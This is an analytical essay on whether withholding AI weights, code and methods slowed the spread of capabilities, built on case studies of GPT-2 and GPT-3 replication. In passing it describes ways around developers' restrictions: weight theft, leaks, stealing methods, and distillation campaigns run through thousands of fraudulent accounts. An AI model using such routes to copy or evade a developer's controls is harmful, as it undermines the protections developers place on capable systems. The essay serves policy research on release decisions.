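# Did withholding AI capability research slow its spread?

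## What can be withheld, and how would we know that it slowed anything?

Withholding, in AI research, means keeping back weights, code, data, methods or access that a developer could have made public, whether temporarily or permanently. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Companies have always kept some of these things private for commercial reasons. Withholding for safety became a public controversy in February 2019, when the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, and did not immediately share the weights of its larger versions. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the decision to a fear that people would use the model to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. Virologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012, after experiments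 on bird flu. In 2026 the American company Anthropic limited its model Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026).

The safety argument for withholding depends on other people getting the capability later than they otherwise would. Critics answer that competent people will rebuild it anyway. Deciding who is right requires knowing what the developer withheld, how a capability can spread despite that, and what would have happened if the developer had published.

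### What a developer can keep back

A developer can hide the existence of a system. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks release options from fully closed to fully open, and places at the closed end a system that only a select group inside the company knows about. Hiding a system is useful because a rival who learns that something works knows where to spend money. But its existence is easy to give away. In March 2026, Fortune found out about Mythos from a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, publicly searchable data store (Fortune, 2026).

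A developer who admits that a system exists can still withhold the methods behind it, including the model's design, the training procedure and the tricks that save computing power. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods are hard to guard because they are held in code, documents and people's heads, and some of the most valuable are short enough to pass on in conversation. Outsiders can also infer some methods from a product's behaviour. The idea behind reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, was easy to notice and copy, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.

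Training code and datasets mostly save a follower labour, whereas a copy of the weights works at once. RAND (2024) observed that a thief who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it, and running a model costs very little compared with training one. A stolen method is of little use without chips and engineers, but someone who has both can apply it to one model after another.

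Withholding each item therefore slows different people. Shevlane and Dafoe use the term "Goldilocks zone" for the position of those whom publication helps most, who are capable enough to apply the knowledge but could not have found it themselves. A new scientific insight helps strong laboratories that had narrowly missed it. Code helps weaker teams, since strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights help anyone who could not pay for the training run. A developer that publishes the paper but keeps the weights, as OpenAI at first did with the larger versions of GPT-2, hinders groups that cannot pay for training but may barely slow those that can.

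The developer also chooses how to hold back its work. It can publish everything, but later. In a staged release, it publishes smaller or weaker versions first and the strongest last. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way, in four sizes over nine months. The developer can also publish the work with a piece missing, or say nothing about it. Another option is structured access, which lets people use a model through a controlled service without giving them its weights. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. A closed model is available only through its developer's service, while an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download.

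Shevlane prefers structured access because he thinks redaction works badly for software. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Microsoft worried about offensive output, so it released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had a working chatbot. Withholding a different piece would not have blocked only the bad uses either. A developer also can't take back what it has published or stop recipients from passing it on, but if it offers the model as a service, it can close an account or remove a feature.

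### How a capability spreads

Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* provides a useful list of routes. Ben Cottier wrote it in 2022 as a set of case studies of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 and eight similar models. Cottier followed the first four routes below. He set aside leaks and espionage because they did not seem to have mattered in his cases. They have mattered since then, and so has distillation, which requires only a login.

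- Open publication: the developer makes the model, code, data or method public, or lets someone else do so.
- Replication: another group deliberately rebuilds a particular model or result from what it knows about it. Cottier's own test is strict. The group must train a model of identical architecture from scratch, and its scores on the same benchmarks (standard tests) may differ from the original's by no more than 2%.
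- Incremental research: a group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something comparable or better.
- Multiple discovery: two groups arrive independently at the same idea or result.
- Leaks: someone with legitimate access lets the thing out, on purpose or by accident. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after its developer had opened a hosted version, in the middle of a staged release. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time: Meta's in March 2023 and Mistral's in January 2024. Code leaks too, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, reported.
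- Theft: an outsider breaks in, or gets an insider to help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal methods, many of which exploit people rather than networks.
- Distillation: a group trains its own model on the outputs of another. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

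Replication is narrower than matching, which means reaching the same performance by any route. Matching is usually what matters for misuse, because an equally capable model is just as useful to a criminal whether or not it was copied from the original.

How a laboratory reached a capability still matters to anyone trying to explain when it did so, and outsiders often cannot tell. Anthropic says that observers mistake the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress for home-grown innovation when a significant part of it came from American models. Anthropic also campaigns for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in that reading. Nobody outside the laboratories can say with confidence how large that part is. An analysis at Just Security calls the gain from any one campaign difficult to measure, and Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* concedes the same about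 Moonshot's Kimi models.

### Lag and delay

The lag is the time from the first system with a capability to the first independent one that matches it. In a hypothetical case, Laboratory A finishes a model in January, announces what it can do and keeps the method secret. Laboratory B has an equally good model the following January. The lag, which can be calculated from those two dates alone, is 12 months.

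The delay caused by withholding is a different quantity: how much later the capability spread than it would have done under open publication.

*delay = date on which others got the capability − date on which they would have got it under openness*

The date after the minus sign is hypothetical, so we have to estimate it. Suppose that B began with too few computers and nobody who had trained a model of that size. Buying the machines, hiring the staff and running the training took ten months, and would have taken just as long even if A had published its recipe. Under openness, B would therefore have matched A in November, so secrecy caused two of the 12 months of lag.

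It helps to see where the two months come from. B can puzzle over the missing method while it waits for its machines, so the slower task sets the date. Call the months needed to work out the method *M*, and the months needed for computers and staff *C*. Under secrecy B needs whichever is larger. Under openness it needs only *C*. The delay is therefore *M − C* if *M* is larger, and zero if it is not. In the example *M* is 12 and *C* is 10. If B had already owned most of its computers, so that *C* was 3, the lag would still have been 12 months but the delay would have been nine. If B had needed only eight months to work out the method, the lag would have been ten months and secrecy would have achieved nothing. (Real projects overlap less neatly, since nobody can start the final training run without a method. The more the tasks have to follow one another, the more a secret costs the follower.)

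Real developers face shortages like B's. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could supply 16,000, according to leaked remarks that Transformer reported. But the delay caused by a shortage isn't fixed, so it can't simply be subtracted from the lag. Better methods reduce the computing power that a given result requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that such improvements halved the requirement for language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If A's recipe would have let B manage with half the machines and finish in six months instead of ten, the delay from withholding it is six months, three times the first answer, even though the lag is the same.

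So the estimate depends on judgement, and careful estimates have wide ranges. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers, other developers would have needed six months to discover GPT-3's capabilities, or the research on scale behind them, with a 90% confidence interval of one to 18 months.

We must also choose whether to imagine one laboratory publishing or the whole field. Suppose that a third laboratory, D, reaches the same result a month after A. If A stays silent and D publishes, A's silence has delayed everyone by a month. If both stay silent, the delay might be a year. Researchers often defend publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set that argument aside and ask which choice they would want "rolled out across the whole field". That seems like good advice, because otherwise every laboratory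 can use the others as an excuse. But the effect of one company's restraint should be measured separately from the effect of a shared norm, because the first can be close to zero while the second is large.

### Who counts as "others"

The hypothetical case has so far considered only one rival, which wants to train such models itself. In an extended version, A also sells access to its model from the first day, and the first open-weight equivalent appears 20 months after A finished. This can be compared with a world in which A published everything, including the weights, at the start.

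| Who is counted | Gets the capability under withholding | Would have got it under openness | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival laboratory that wants to train its own model | month 12 | month 10 | 2 months |
| A member of the public who wants weights to download | month 20 | month 0 | 20 months |
| A customer with a login | month 0 | month 0 | none |

All three answers are correct, and which one matters depends on the feared harm. For a race between companies, the relevant figure is the rival's two months. For someone removing a model's safeguards in private, it is the 20 months, because that person needs the weights. Misuse that the developer fails to notice or block requires only a login, and logins spread further than a list of approved companies suggests. David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that thousands of people at the 40 companies with Mythos probably had access to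 it. By then Anthropic was already investigating a report of unauthorised use through an outside vendor.

Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, while outside researchers waited 23 months for comparable weights. Arguments about withholding often go wrong because one side cites the strongest rival and the other cites the general public. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against judging a disclosure by the most capable wrongdoers alone. Many people who might misuse a model cannot rebuild it from a paper, though a state may be able to.

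### Which cases come to light

Groups that try to match a withheld model usually announce the result only if they succeed, so even a careful estimate works from a skewed sample that makes catching up look easier than it was. Cottier knew of only two explicit attempts to replicate GPT-3. One succeeded, and the other, by the volunteer collective EleutherAI, had not. Outsiders could follow EleutherAI's attempt because it worked in the open, but a company that had spent a few million dollars on a failed copy would have had little reason to disclose it.

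Any list of cases also omits successful secrets, meaning methods that a laboratory has kept entirely to itself and that nobody else has found. DeepMind had its model Gopher for about a year before publishing a paper on it, and we know this only because the paper gives the date. Like the unreported failures, this omission makes withholding look less effective than it may have been, but we don't know how large either effect is.

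The choice of test can make the measured lag longer or shorter. Cottier calls his 2% threshold somewhat arbitrary, and the successful replication of GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, only just met it, with accuracy about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks. A 1% threshold would have left GPT-3 without a replica and made the lag longer. A broad average can also hide the ability that led the developer to withhold the model. A follower may match a restricted model on general knowledge and mathematics and still be months behind at hacking, or it may already have caught up at hacking despite a lower average.

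## How long did it take others to rebuild GPT-2?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and could continue a short prompt with a page or more of mostly coherent text. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 8 million web pages, collected from links that Reddit users had upvoted. On the same day, OpenAI published a technical paper, the code for generating text, and a smaller version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger versions.

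OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared fake news, abusive posts, impersonation and spam. The decision divided AI researchers, who were used to sharing their work openly, as *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) pointed out. OpenAI did not expect to stop capable researchers, and wrote that some could already reproduce and publish its results. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first and to give the field more time for discussion.

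In February OpenAI gave no schedule for the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It adopted staged release in May, when it published the version with 355 million parameters and began sharing the two largest with selected partners. It published that version partly because it believed many others could already train a model as good.

Counted in days from the announcement, the releases and the main copies came in this order:

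| Day | Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 February | OpenAI publishes the paper and the 124M model |
| about 78 | early May | OpenAI releases the 355M model |
| about 104 | late May | A team in Seattle describes Grover, with up to 1.5B parameters |
| about 110 | early June | Connor Leahy announces a 1.5B copy, then decides not to release it |
| 180 | 13 August | NVIDIA announces an 8.3B model |
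| 187 | 20 August | OpenAI releases the 774M model |
| about 190 | late August | Two Brown University graduates release OpenGPT-2, with 1.5B parameters |
| 264 | 5 November | OpenAI releases the full 1.5B model |

### The copies

The first known independent model of GPT-2's size was Grover, built at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) reused GPT-2's architecture but trained it on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Training the largest version took two weeks and about $25,000 of computing, and collecting the articles cost another $10,000.

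Grover had learned only to write news, so it was not a replica of GPT-2. But it was good at writing fake news, which was one of the things OpenAI feared. On average, human raters scored a set of propaganda articles 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness, and Grover's rewrites of them 2.42. The smaller Grover models also predicted news text much better than GPT-2 models of the same size. So by day 104 at the latest, a university team probably had the ability that OpenAI was most worried about.

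In early June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5B model. He said he would publish it on 1 July, 137 days after GPT-2 was announced, unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He reported in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project had taken about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google let him train the model on its chips for free. He had never used those chips or this type of model before.

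Six days later Leahy changed his mind. He had also learned, with OpenAI's help, that his copy was poor. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. On one standard test, LAMBADA, his model scored 109 and GPT-2 scored 8.6. On two others his scores were roughly two and six times GPT-2's. In an *Addendum* he judged his model less dangerous than the smallest version of GPT-2 that OpenAI had already published, though he thought its faults were easy to fix.

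By August, the chipmaker NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type as GPT-2 with 5.6 times as many parameters. NVIDIA's *MegatronLM* describes training it on 512 processors, and NVIDIA published the training code. A week after NVIDIA announced the model, OpenAI disclosed that it had spoken since February with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nobody had yet released a model as large as the full GPT-2.

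The figure of "more than five" is uncertain. OpenAI did not name the groups, date their work or give any scores, and Leahy's case shows that someone can sincerely but wrongly claim to have replicated GPT-2. Other groups may also have succeeded without OpenAI hearing about it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admitted in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they had been largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going.

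Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released the first full-size copy that anyone could download. They had been master's students at Brown University and had no experience with language models. Their release came after OpenAI's August release and before day 196, when MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Cohen about it. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google donated. Like OpenAI, they collected pages linked from Reddit, but they had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned the text because their attempts to ask were unsuccessful.

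The two Brown graduate students who built OpenGPT-2 reported "similar perplexities over most datasets" to GPT-2's. That is a looser standard than the 2% threshold Cottier later applied to copies of GPT-3. WIRED tried both models and noticed similarities in the writing. OpenGPT-2 was probably close enough to GPT-2 for most purposes, including most misuse. The dataset the pair had built to replace OpenAI's outlasted the model. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) describes a surge of interest in it after chatbots became popular.

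### Why copying was easy

GPT-2 contained little that was new. OpenAI called it a direct scale-up of its earlier model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and the data, so anyone who had read both papers knew the basic design. The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, guessed fairly accurately how much money and time a copy would take. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, put the cost at $50,000 for a month's training on 80 graphics processors, or perhaps twice that with trial and error, and expected a successful copy to take at least a couple of months.

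The details OpenAI left out did matter to beginners. Leahy did not know how OpenAI varied the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, and he was unsure of several other settings. He also had to use a different method of adjusting the weights, because the one he believed OpenAI used needed more memory than his chips had. He had at least as much hardware as OpenAI but still got a bad model.

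Gokaslan and Cohen, of Brown, were no more experienced, but they started from Grover's code and settings, which Zellers's team had published, and changed little. The two attempts also differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the missing training details were an obstacle to amateurs until another laboratory published a substitute. Gokaslan and Cohen also used the text encoder that OpenAI had released with its small models, and adapted someone else's published software for collecting web pages. OpenAI had no control over the release of that software or of Grover's code.

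The publicity gave people a reason to rebuild GPT-2. Howard argued that the hard part of developing a technology is often showing that it can be done at all. The paper alone would have shown that to specialists. The dispute over withholding the model attracted others, including the Brown pair, who rebuilt it because OpenAI had not released it and because they wanted to show how easy that was. Leahy also disagreed with OpenAI's policy when he started talking about his copy. Solaiman and colleagues found people on online forums discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to the media attention. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The publicity probably made the public's wait somewhat shorter than it would have been after a quiet refusal.

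### How much of the wait did withholding cause?

For laboratories able to train such a model, the lag was at most about 104 days. It may have been much less, since any of the undated replications could have come earlier. The information OpenAI withheld probably explains little of this lag. The Grover team needed news articles, which OpenAI's dataset would not have supplied in the right form, and then two weeks of training. OpenAI's training code might have saved the team a few weeks of programming. NVIDIA mainly had to work out how to spread a much larger model over many processors, and nothing OpenAI withheld was likely to solve that problem. A reasonable estimate is that withholding delayed laboratories that wanted to train their own model by between zero and two months, probably towards the low end. Laboratories that only wanted to study the finished GPT-2 waited longer, perhaps three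 and a half months, unless OpenAI accepted them as partners.

Members of the public who wanted the full-size weights would have had them on day 0 under open publication. They got them at about day 190, from Brown. Withholding caused all of that delay, because downloading a file takes no preparation.

Counting OpenAI's intermediate releases hardly changes the figure. According to OpenAI, people surveyed by its partners at Cornell University gave text from the 355M model a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the full model. The 774M model was therefore nearly as credible as the full model, which OpenAI was still withholding, but the public waited about six months for it too, since it came out only a few days before the Brown copy.

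OpenAI was only partly responsible for the six-month delay. If the Grover team had posted its largest model in May, the public would have had something comparable, at least for news, almost three months sooner. Unnamed groups that had replicated GPT-2 also contributed to the delay by not releasing their models. Some may have kept them private for ordinary commercial reasons, since OpenAI mentioned that its conversations with these groups touched on proprietary systems. Others deliberately followed OpenAI's example, and how much credit OpenAI deserves for that is part of the dispute over whether withholding GPT-2 was worthwhile.

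### Was it theatre?

Critics said that withholding GPT-2 was futile, and some called it a publicity stunt. On day 5, Hugh Zhang argued in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that withholding the model was unnecessary for safety and bad for research. Cohen told MIT Technology Review that the decision slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because models like GPT-2 were the best tools for spotting their own output.

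The dates support the charge that withholding GPT-2 was futile against well-funded groups. A government planning a disinformation campaign could have had its own model by the summer for around $100,000 or less, and Howard thought such groups were the most serious threat. OpenAI came to a similar view. Solaiman and colleagues expected staged release to affect mainly people with low or middling skills and resources.

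The six months did delay those people, although it is unclear how many of them would have used the model harmfully. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse by November. Falling costs would eventually have let these people train a version themselves anyway. By 2024, training the smallest version from scratch took 90 minutes and cost $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

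The final stage is the hardest to defend as protection, because for about 74 days OpenAI held back a model while anyone could download a close equivalent. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, and said it had kept to its plan to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from.

Dates can't settle whether OpenAI was seeking attention, but there is some evidence on each side. OpenAI let journalists try the full model at launch, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* recounts, while researchers working on defences at first got only a weaker version, as Rowan Zellers of the Grover team complained in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. That seems odd for a company trying to help people prepare.

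On the other hand, OpenAI's announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which comes from a headline that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell calls overwrought. The company wrote that it was "not sure" withholding the full model was "the right decision today". Nearly a year earlier, it had predicted in its charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. OpenAI also said it wanted a public discussion, so the attention served that purpose as well as its reputation. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted", which seems about right.

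Defenders were thinking mostly about later models. Eric Zelikman replied to Zhang on day 17 with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* in The Gradient. He argued that wider access to AI is not good in itself, and that its uses matter more as it becomes more powerful. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one.

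A similar argument from Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, changed Leahy's mind after an hour's conversation with Clark and two colleagues had failed to. Leahy wrote in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that someone will eventually build something truly dangerous, and that researchers need accepted safety norms before that happens. He thought they should be able to delay a release without ridicule, even if their fears turn out to be wrong. On this view, GPT-2 was a good model to practise on because a mistake would do little harm. Clark has since conceded, in an essay quoted in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024), that the problem is like financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of predicting when.

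Other groups did adopt the norm. In May Hugging Face, a language software company, decided not to release a large GPT-2 model behind its chatbot. Zellers wrote on day 151 that OpenAI's experiment had partly inspired his team's policy for Grover. The team published the smaller versions and shared the largest with research teams that applied, more than 30 by then. In August the start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator, the same size as the GPT-2 and Grover models already public. These decisions all came before anyone had published a full-size copy, so they support the defenders' claim that other groups would cooperate voluntarily. The evidence that OpenAI caused them is good for Grover but weaker for AI21. Leahy gave up little by holding back his model, since it didn't work, and one commenter on his essay called the gesture purely symbolic.

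But a voluntary norm of this kind lasts only until one capable group rejects it, and two students with donated computing were capable enough. A milder norm survived. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had originally criticised OpenAI's delay, according to Shevlane and Dafoe. When Salesforce released its own large language model, CTRL, that autumn, it included an analysis of what such models might do to society.

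## Why did an open equivalent of GPT-3 take two years?

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as GPT-2, and could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt. This time OpenAI did not release the full model's weights. It described the design and training settings in the paper, kept the training code private, and let people use the model through an online service.

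Cottier's case studies are the fullest attempt to measure how GPT-3-like models spread. He spent about 500 hours on the project, mostly between April and August 2022. He read what developers had published and consulted about 30 experts, around 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He studied nine models in detail and surveyed others more briefly. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, he counts a model as GPT-3-like if its developer used at least 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it to predict text, about a third of what GPT-3 took. He admits that this is a flawed measure of ability, since a developer can waste computing power.

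The results are one analyst's judgements, and the dates are more reliable than the explanations. Most come with a 90% confidence interval, but this is usually a range Cottier would bet on, not one calculated from a statistical sample. He warned in his summary for Rethink Priorities that many of his main conclusions were "not supported by much hard evidence".

### Seven months or 23

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after GPT-3 came out. Outside researchers waited 23 months for Meta's OPT-175B, the first model similar to GPT-3 in size and design whose weights they could obtain.

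| Model | Developer | Finished training | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | about October 2019 | May 2020 | withheld |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | withheld |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about June 2021 | August 2021 | withheld |
| PaLM | Google | about November 2021 | April 2022 | withheld |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | January 2022 | February 2022 | open, but a much smaller model |
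| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | for researchers, on request |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | open |

Both figures depend on the starting date. Cottier counts from when OpenAI published GPT-3, but he thinks OpenAI had finished training it about seven months earlier. Measured from the end of GPT-3's training to the end of each later model's training, DeepMind's lag was about 14 months and Meta's about 27. The public also saw none of DeepMind's progress at the time. The South Korean company Naver announced the first publicly known GPT-3-like model, HyperClova, a year after GPT-3, and Cottier gives only even odds that it was as capable.

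The 23-month figure also understates the delay, because OPT-175B was not fully open. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied, under a non-commercial licence, and Cottier guessed that about 1,000 people would qualify. People without research credentials had to wait for BLOOM, which BigScience released 26 months after GPT-3. BigScience was an open collaboration that the company Hugging Face started with French state research bodies.

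### Was OPT-175B really as good?

Meta set out to copy GPT-3, and in *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) called the resulting model, OPT-175B, "comparable". With no examples in the prompt, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. With one or more examples, its average score was lower than GPT-3's, which matters because learning from examples was GPT-3's best-known ability. They also found that OPT-175B responded poorly to direct instructions and easily got stuck repeating itself, and they thought the technology premature for commercial use.

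Cottier first accepted OPT-175B as a replica because it narrowly met his 2% threshold. In January 2023 he added a correction, writing that OPT-175B and BLOOM were very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Commenters on his post had told him that people who used OPT found it much worse than its scores suggested. He replied that he probably would not class it as a successful replication if he were starting again.

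One of those commenters pointed out that OpenAI kept improving the service, so people who complained in 2022 may have been comparing OPT with a better GPT-3 than the 2020 version. Cottier answered that Meta had used the original scores for its main comparison. This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but the disappointed users may still have had a later GPT-3 in mind.

Other tests don't settle whether open models matched GPT-3. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) compares models on six standard tests without examples in the prompt. The largest OPT model matches GPT-3, while BLOOM falls behind, probably in part because its developers trained it on many languages. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tested 30 models under standardized conditions. Open models trailed the others on all the core tasks, though OPT-175B, BLOOM and a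 Chinese model, GLM-130B, had greatly narrowed the gap. But the most accurate model was a later one from OpenAI, trained to follow instructions, so the gap is weak evidence of how open models compared with the original GPT-3.

An open equivalent of GPT-3 took at least 23 months and perhaps more than three years, depending on what counts as equivalent. OPT-175B was probably close to the 2020 GPT-3 on short test questions but weaker in ordinary use. In November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that nobody could yet simply download a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3. The Falcon developers reported in 2023 that their open 40-billion-parameter model beat it.

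### Money, skill and the decision to try

Cottier concluded that computing power held followers back most, and expertise second. He compared what OpenAI and Meta spent, with his 90% intervals in brackets:

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12M ($5M–$33M) | $1.7M ($1.5M–$2.3M) |
| All computing, including experiments | $49M ($15M–$130M) | $6M ($4M–$10M) |
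| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The final training run became about seven times cheaper, mainly because chips improved. OpenAI used NVIDIA's V100, while Meta used its successor, the A100, which rented for a similar price but had two and a half times the peak speed and memory. Published research and free software also made the job easier. The two models were the same size but may not have been equally good, so the comparison is better evidence of how much the price of training a model that size fell than of the price of matching GPT-3's abilities.

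A model needed more than size to match GPT-3's abilities. PanGu-alpha, which Huawei and several Chinese institutions built in about October 2020, had more parameters than GPT-3, but its developers trained it on only about 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 300 billion for GPT-3. Cottier was 90% confident that PanGu-alpha was clearly worse than GPT-3.

Expertise reduces the bill, and Cottier wrote a simple model of how. In slightly rearranged form:

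*budget = K × P × R ÷ U*

At list price, renting enough A100 chips for the final run would cost about $0.8 million if they always worked at full theoretical speed. A leading laboratory that owns its chips might pay 30% of list price, achieve 50% of theoretical speed, and use twice the final run's computing in total, including experiments and failures, for a budget of about $1 million. For a less experienced team that rents its chips, Cottier suggests 63% of list price, 30% of theoretical speed and five times the final run's computing, for a budget of about $8.6 million. The laboratory's cheaper chips account for about a factor of two in that difference, and its greater skill for the other factor of four.

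At Meta, Zhang and colleagues needed skill to keep their training run going. They trained on 992 A100 GPUs and had to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months because of hardware failures. At other times the model's error rose sharply, and they had to go back to an earlier saved copy and lower the learning rate.

EleutherAI, a volunteer collective founded to copy GPT-3, is the best example of a group that lacked computing power. Google's free chips were not enough, so the group turned to CoreWeave, a cloud company that wanted to test its hardware and lent it chips for free. The resulting model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters and performed significantly worse.

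Sid Black, who did most of the work on that model, told Cottier that the group probably could have replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. After reading Cottier's doubts in a draft, Black put the chance that the group had the necessary talent at 40 to 50%. Cottier thought that was overconfident, but his own estimates of the group's chances of success with enough chips were rough: "more than 20%" in one post and 65% in another. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, said the group had "probably got a bit lucky" even with the smaller model, because it could do so little testing.

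Most of the 23 months Meta took to publish its equivalent of GPT-3 passed before it started the project. The project lasted 78 days and ended in January 2022, so it must have begun around October 2021, some 17 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta then took another four months to publish after training ended. Lack of money cannot explain the delay. Meta may have been waiting for cheaper chips and better software, and in 2021 it gained experience on other large models, but it may also just have had other priorities.

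Other developers could have released an open equivalent before Meta did. Cottier counted nine GPT-3-like models that others built before Meta's OPT-175B, but none of those developers made the weights widely available. If AI21 Labs, a start-up, had posted the weights of Jurassic-1-Jumbo when it announced the model, the wait would have been about 15 months. But AI21's business was selling access to its models. According to Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, ethical concerns were the most important reason Google held models back. The two-year wait resulted from all these decisions, only some of which had to do with safety.

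### What did each secret cost?

Because OpenAI published some parts of its work and withheld others, Cottier could ask what difference each choice made. His estimates, again with 90% intervals, are:

| Part of the work | OpenAI's choice | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| The GPT-3 paper and the research on scale behind it | published | another developer would otherwise have needed 6 months (1–18) to find the same thing |
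| Training settings | published | saved a copier 8% of its computing (1–20%), or about $440,000 |
| Training code | withheld | cost EleutherAI 2 months (1–6) and Meta 2 weeks (1–6) |

He also thought that the lack of ready-made data, and of code to prepare it, cost EleutherAI about four weeks (1–10).

Withholding the code accounts for little of the 23-month lag. Meta's engineers could write their own code and use what others had published. Their model's settings largely followed OpenAI's paper. Megatron-LM, which NVIDIA had released for training large models, grew out of the company's 2019 copy of GPT-2's design. In April 2021, NVIDIA researchers explained how to use the software across thousands of chips. Meta, AI21, EleutherAI and BigScience all used it. Part of Meta's training text came from the Pile, a dataset that EleutherAI had assembled without funding. As with GPT-2, OpenAI's secrecy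 was effective only until others published substitutes. Cottier calls this process a diffusion cascade, in which each published piece makes the next copy easier, even if the original developer publishes nothing more.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that scaling up language models was so useful and its benefits so predictable. OpenAI researchers had reported in January 2020 that a model's error falls smoothly and predictably as its developer adds parameters, data and computing power. GPT-3 then showed how useful the lower error was in practice. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Gopher, told Cottier that DeepMind was already building larger models but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both companies' work by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months.

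That six-month figure is also his estimate of how long another developer would have needed to find the insight unaided, so the two estimates do not support each other. He started with a weighted average of three estimates of how much earlier GPT-3 arrived than people would have expected: 25 months, based on the average trend in computing for AI models (weighted 30%); two months, based on the upper edge of that trend (50%); and 12 months, based on one researcher's offhand remark (20%). This gave 11 months, which he cut to six, partly because Turc thought GPT-3 impressive but not surprising, and partly because interest in language models was already growing. Without the average trend, the starting figure would have been about five months.

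Better evidence could test these guesses:

- Planning records at DeepMind and Google would show when each company decided to pay for a model of GPT-3's size, and why.
- An experiment could give similar teams the same paper, with the training code for only half of them, and time how long each took to build a small model.
- OpenAI could run the original GPT-3 against OPT-175B on identical prompts, to settle whether Meta had made a copy at all.

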